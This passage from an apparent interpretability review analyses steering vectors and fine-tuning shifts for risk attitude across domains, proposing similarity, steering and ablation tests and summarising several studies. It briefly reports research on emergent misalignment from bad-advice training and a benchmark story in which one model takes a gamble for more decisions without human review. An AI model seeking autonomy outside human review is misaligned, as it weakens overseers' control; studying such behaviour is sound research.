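The 800 coding vectors are harder to explain in this way. The squared cosines between any direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so at least one of the 800 must have a cosine of no more than 1/√800, or about 0.035, with the common direction. The vectors had a length of about 20, so a component of 20 × 0.035 = 0.7 would have to be enough to make the model write code. But a random vector of length 20 in this model's 2,048 dimensions typically has a component of about 0.44 along any given direction,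 and about one in 18 would have at least 0.7 in the right direction. If that component alone were enough, these random vectors should make the model write code too, which would be easy to check.

The averages of these vectors are also a problem for the reply. The average of the first 20 coding vectors made the model write code only after it was rescaled, because the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. If the vectors worked through a shared component, the average should have worked without rescaling, since averaging leaves that component at its average size. A simple linear effect along one direction at layer 8 can't account for this result.

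The common component might instead appear in later layers, which could turn many different inputs into the same intermediate result. Steering experiments on risk by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues suggested something similar, since vectors that were largely separate at first relied on some of the same directions later in the model. But for the coding vectors, the agreement at layer 16 is expected because the search was designed to produce it.

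For risk attitude, researchers could test the reply by training ten vectors on Gemma's risky choices, each with a different random seed and a different part of the data. If every vector has a cosine of 0.71 with a common direction and the rest of each vector is unrelated to the others, averaging the ten will mostly cancel the unrelated parts and give a vector with a cosine of about 0.95 with the common direction. To avoid circularity, the researchers could split each vector into its part along the average of the other nine and the remainder. They could then add each part to the original model separately, with random vectors of the same length as controls. If the shared-component account is right, the part along the average should change both choices and self-descriptions about as much as the whole vector does, and the remainder should do no more than the random vectors.

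Success would show that the vectors work through one component, but the original model might still not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers would have to replace the component of the unmodified Gemma's activations along the vectors' average with a typical value. If Gemma uses the component, its choices and its descriptions of itself should then respond less to changes in the prompt that normally make it bolder or more cautious.

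## Whether one direction carries a learned disposition into other domains

If a model has one general direction for risk attitude, training it to gamble with money should also make it more willing to recommend a risky operation. The original experiments on risky choices can't show whether this happens, because their training questions already covered money, houses and, in the Gemma version, social media posts. A model could have learned something separate about each kind of stake.

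### Three tests

A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on lotteries and another on health decisions, with the riskier option always the right answer. The shared-direction view would then have to pass three tests:

- Similarity: both kinds of training shift the model's activations in nearly the same direction.
- Steering: adding the lottery shift to the original model makes its health decisions riskier.
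- Ablation: removing the risk direction from the lottery-trained model makes its health decisions as cautious as they were before training.

| Test | Shared direction | Separate directions | Broad character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | High | Low | High, with much of the overlap along a persona direction |
| Steering | Riskier health decisions | Little change, unless the lottery shift also contains a health direction | Riskier health decisions, and changes in other traits |
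| Ablation | Transfer disappears | Most of the transfer remains | Some transfer remains until the persona direction goes too |

The similarity test also needs a control model, like the one suggested earlier for impatience, trained on the same questions but with no consistent preference, because the shared format alone could make the shifts look alike.

The result of the ablation test depends on where the direction comes from. Training added nearly the same vector to Gemma 3 12B's activations on every text, so removing that vector would undo most of the training, and the transfer would disappear whichever view is right. A fair test would remove a direction that researchers found in the original model using only lotteries. If lottery training had changed lottery and health decisions along different directions, removing the lottery direction would leave the change in health decisions in place.

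Here is an example with invented numbers. Before training, a model picks the risky option in 40% of health questions. After training on lotteries, it picks the risky option in 60%, so the transfer is 20 percentage points. When researchers remove the direction from the trained model, the figure falls to 55%. The share of the transfer that depends on the direction is then

(60 − 55) / (60 − 40) = 25%

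The direction accounts for a quarter of the transfer, and something else has to explain the rest.

This calculation assumes that ablation wouldn't have affected the original model. Suppose removing the same direction from the original model lowers its figure from 40% to 37%. The gap between the two models is then 55 − 37 = 18 points, so the direction accounts for only 2 of the original 20 points, or 10%.

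No published study seems to have run all three tests on risky choices. Each available experiment covers part of one test, often with a different kind of training or none at all.

### How far lottery training carries over

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much transfer there is to explain. The researchers trained six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on choices between two lotteries, using a utility function to decide which answer was right. The most risk-seeking function, in its standard form, values a coin flip for $100 at about $89. Their most effective method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the target answer more likely relative to the alternative. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices matched those of the most risk-seeking function on 98.3% of new lotteries.

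The researchers then gave some of the trained models DOSPERT, the questionnaire about risky activities also used in the steering experiments. It covers finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The model trained on the boldest function was the most willing to take financial risks, but the models differed much less in the other four domains. Wang, Li and Chen suggest that the lotteries may have mainly changed the models' attitude to financial risk.

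That is less transfer than the shared-direction view predicts. The view could still be right if pushing activations along the shared direction only weakly changes answers about health or ethics, but then the direction would carry little of the risk attitude into those domains. The boldest model also rated risky situations as less dangerous, so the training may have changed its estimates of danger as well as its preferences. DOSPERT measures self-descriptions, not choices. The researchers didn't measure activations, so the experiment can't show what produced the transfer.

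*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a finer training method that could be useful for the three tests. The researchers calculated how strongly an agent with the target preference would favour one option over the other in each pair, trained Llama 3.1 8B to match those odds, and tested it on new menus of options. A model trained this way could become moderately bolder instead of learning to take every gamble, which would make it easier to detect both increases and decreases in boldness in other domains.

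### How the shift varies between prompts

Nobody seems to have compared the shifts from training on two different domains of risky choice. The closest result is from Nadaf, who found a similarity of 0.90 between models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, but those models learned to give harmful as well as risky advice.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined how closely the shift in activations that fine-tuning causes on training prompts matches the shift on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on risky financial advice and, in a separate run, one of them on insecure code. They then measured the shift on the training prompts and on hundreds of new prompts, without including any answers.

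For each new prompt, they tried to rebuild the shift x from what they had seen in training. They started with the average training shift μ and added up to 128 principal components v₁, v₂, …, the directions along which the training shifts varied most:

x̂ = μ + ((x − μ)·v₁)v₁ + ((x − μ)·v₂)v₂ + …

For example, suppose the average training shift is (3, 0) and the shift on a new prompt is (3, 4). Their cosine similarity is 9/(3 × 5) = 0.6. If the training shifts also varied along (0, 1), adding 4 times that direction to the average would give (3, 4) and raise the similarity to 1.

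At the last token of the prompt, the similarity between the rebuilt and actual shifts rose steadily as the researchers added components, reaching about 0.7 to 0.9 with all 128. The reconstruction included the average shift from the start, so the similarity would have begun close to 1 if fine-tuning had shifted every prompt by the same vector. A single constant vector therefore misses a substantial part of the shift. Even all 128 components leave between about a fifth and a half of the squared length unexplained.

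Zhang and colleagues found that adding the constant part, the average training shift, to the original model's activations on new prompts brought them closer to the fine-tuned model's activations at layer 32, but not always at layer 64, the last layer. The 128 components also captured far more of the new shifts' squared length than the roughly 2.5% that 128 random directions would capture in these models' 5,120 dimensions. But the formula uses each new prompt's actual shift to set how much of each component to add. The result therefore shows that the new shifts lie largely within the same set of directions as the training shifts, but not that they could have been predicted.

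These results don't contradict the nearly constant vector in Gemma. The Gemma experiments measured what an adapter added at a single layer, while Zhang and colleagues measured the total change in the residual stream halfway through the model and at the end. By then, many layers have processed the change, and they can turn even a constant input into one that varies with the prompt. Their models had also trained on whole answers in prose or code, which may teach more than one-letter answers do.

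The training components rebuilt the shift better on new prompts where the original model's activations overlapped more with its activations on the training prompts. At layer 32, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the reconstruction worked, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, the curve based on overlap with the training prompts explained only 26%.

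If risky choices work in a similar way, lottery training should affect answers to investment questions more than answers to surgery questions, because the original model represents investment questions more like lotteries. That fits the DOSPERT results. Transfer would also be a matter of degree, with one part of the shift constant across all domains and other parts limited to similar prompts. The similarity test should therefore compare shifts on individual prompts as well as their averages. This reasoning rests on only three combinations of model, training data and test prompts.

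### Using one game's direction in another

The experiments most relevant to the steering test use directions found without fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues found a betting direction that changed how much models staked on a slot machine, and they also studied two other games. In the investment game, the model could leave safely or choose among three gambles of increasing variance, all losing money on average. In the "mystery wheel", a game like roulette, the model never learned how often each zone came up.

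They first looked for a direction that distinguished rounds of games that ended in bankruptcy from rounds in which the model chose to stop. On Gemma-2-9B, the probes for the three games were almost perpendicular to one another, with average cosine similarities of 0.03 to 0.04. A regression trained on the slot machine even classified its "risky" features as safe on the mystery wheel.

The games had a little more in common when the researchers compared differences between averages. An axis built from two of the games partly separated bankruptcies from voluntary stops in the third. Given one random round of each kind, it ranked them correctly 80% of the time on the slot machine, 74% in the investment game and 52% on the mystery wheel. Random axes scored 61% to 69%, so the shared axis did only modestly better than they did on the first two games and worse on the wheel. In Gemma, the shared axis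 also overlapped with how much money the model had left. Since a player about to go bankrupt usually has little money, the axis may not represent risk attitude at all.

Steering gave a more positive result. The researchers tested four directions, one from each game and one shared by all three, on every game, for a total of twelve combinations. They set aside two combinations in advance because the slot-machine and mystery-wheel directions were nearly perpendicular. Of the other ten, seven changed behaviour as predicted, but the researchers had required eight for success.

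All three combinations that targeted the mystery wheel failed, and the other seven worked. One of the three used the wheel's own direction, so the failures are stronger evidence about the wheel than about transfer. Gemma already chose to spin in 82% of rounds, which left little room for an increase. Only four of the ten combinations applied one game's direction to a different game, and three of those worked. This is some evidence for a common direction, or at least for overlapping ones. But all three games involve betting money at bad odds, and the number of successes doesn't measure how large the effects were compared with those on the original game.

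### Why the lottery and card-game vectors seem to disagree

Two other steering results seem to point in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues found that a vector derived from lottery choices changed how dangerous a model said various activities were. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, vectors derived from a model's choices in a card or balloon game kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

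| | Lottery vector | Own-choice vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B | Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from other families |
| Strength | Up to 900 times a unit vector | One standard deviation of the activations along the vector |
| Layers | Best layer for each task | Same middle layers for both games |
| Controls | Vectors built in two other ways | Eight random vectors per model |
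| Outcome in the new task | Ratings of danger | Number of cards or pumps chosen |

The most important difference is probably in the outcomes measured. A vector that makes gambles more appealing could also make bungee jumping sound less dangerous to a model without changing how it plays a different game. The lottery experiment also tested choices, but only between lotteries.

The strength of the push may also explain much of the disagreement, because 7% is a ratio. One vector from the card game moved card choices by 0.85 in log-odds and balloon choices by 0.12. If the effects grew in proportion to strength, a push eight times as strong would move balloon choices by 0.96, more than the normal push moved card choices. A strong enough push can therefore have a clear effect on a new task even when the vector is mostly specific to the old one.

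The lottery pushes were probably very strong by this standard. If Gemma-2-9B's activations varied equally along all 3,584 dimensions, a standard deviation of 900 would require a residual stream length of about 54,000. The lengths reported for other models in these experiments are far smaller, such as 202 to 355 in Qwen3-32B. This is only a rough guide, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others.

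The 7% result is the better test of transfer because only the game changed. However, both kinds of vector may represent how good a gamble looks instead of risk attitude. Researchers could compare the two results directly by adding the lottery vector, at a strength measured in standard deviations, to a model playing the card and balloon games.

Weak transfer between tasks also occurs with traits other than risk attitude. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that vectors for writing traits often had a different effect on summaries and emails than in the setting they came from. Vectors for second-person narration and for structuring text with headers transferred poorly, while a vector for tweet style had a stronger effect in the new settings.

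The ablation test has the least evidence. Lee and colleagues removed their betting direction and saw smaller bets, but their models had not been trained to gamble. In research on emergent misalignment, removing a direction found in one misaligned model made many others more aligned, including models trained on different topics. This is close to the required result, but the models had learned to give bad advice, and the direction represents misalignment rather than risk attitude. A similar experiment on models trained to choose lotteries would show whether their riskier answers in other domains also depend on a shared direction.

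### Stable rankings across tasks

Behavioural studies examine whether models not trained to gamble are consistently bold or cautious. Sun and colleagues found that all the models except Grok 4 ranked in the same order from cautious to aggressive in the drone, patient and investment tasks.

With all six models included, the rankings for patients and investments agree perfectly, but each has a correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.33 with the drone ranking (p = 0.469). Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Of the 15 pairs, ten keep their order and five, all involving Grok 4, reverse it, which gives (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33.

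The three tasks' agreement on the order of the remaining five models is hard to explain by chance, even though one model was left out after the results were seen. If each task ranked the six models at random, the probability that at least one group of five would have the same order in all three tasks is at most 6/14,400, or 1 in 2,400. The ranking is stable although the models' attitudes covered only a narrow part of the range among the 100 human participants.

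*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* examines sensitivity to domain more closely. Each choice is between a sure amount and a gamble with a 50% chance of a higher payoff and a 50% chance of a lower one. The researchers first recorded how each model chose between plain numbers. They needed this baseline because several models became more cautious as the stakes rose, so a difference between two domains could just reflect different amounts. They then tested 21 conditions. Eight used tokens with various beneficiaries and consequences, and 13 used realistic stories about subjects such as medicine, farming and an AI system's access to computing power.

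Claude Opus 5 became more cautious than its baseline in nine of the 13 stories but in none of the token conditions. Claude Sonnet 5 didn't shift clearly in any condition, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each shifted in only one, a story about a pension fund. Older models from the same families were much more sensitive to the context, which changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13.

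This consistency may have little to do with risk attitude. The researchers suggest that newer models increasingly calculate expected values and pick the option with the higher one, whatever the story. In one story, an AI system can either make 34 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with a 50% chance of making 80 and a 50% chance of making 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated the gamble's expected value as 45 and took it. Opus 5 also calculated the expected value but turned the gamble down, even though its sure option was only 14. It wrote that this was partly because more autonomy wasn't valuable in itself. Models' written explanations don't always reflect how they reached an answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

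A model that calculates expected value in every domain will look equally risk-neutral in all of them, even if it has no direction for risk attitude. The ranking found by Sun and colleagues doesn't require a shared direction either, though this explanation fits it less well because drone flights and medical assessments don't come with stated odds and payoffs.

Suppose two models each have an activation made up of two numbers, where the first determines financial choices and the second medical ones. A cautious model is at (−2, −2) and a bold one at (2, 2), perhaps because one company trained its model to be careful about both subjects. The bold model takes more risks in both domains, so the models rank the same way in each. Yet pushing the cautious model along (1, 0) makes only its financial choices riskier, and training it on lotteries might do the same. A stable ranking of different models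 therefore doesn't show what the three tests measure, which is the effect of changing a single model.

A direction shared across domains doesn't guarantee that models will rank the same on risk-taking in every domain, either. Grok 4 could have one general direction for risk and still take the most risk of any model when piloting drones and the least when investing, if its training had also taught it specific rules about handling money.
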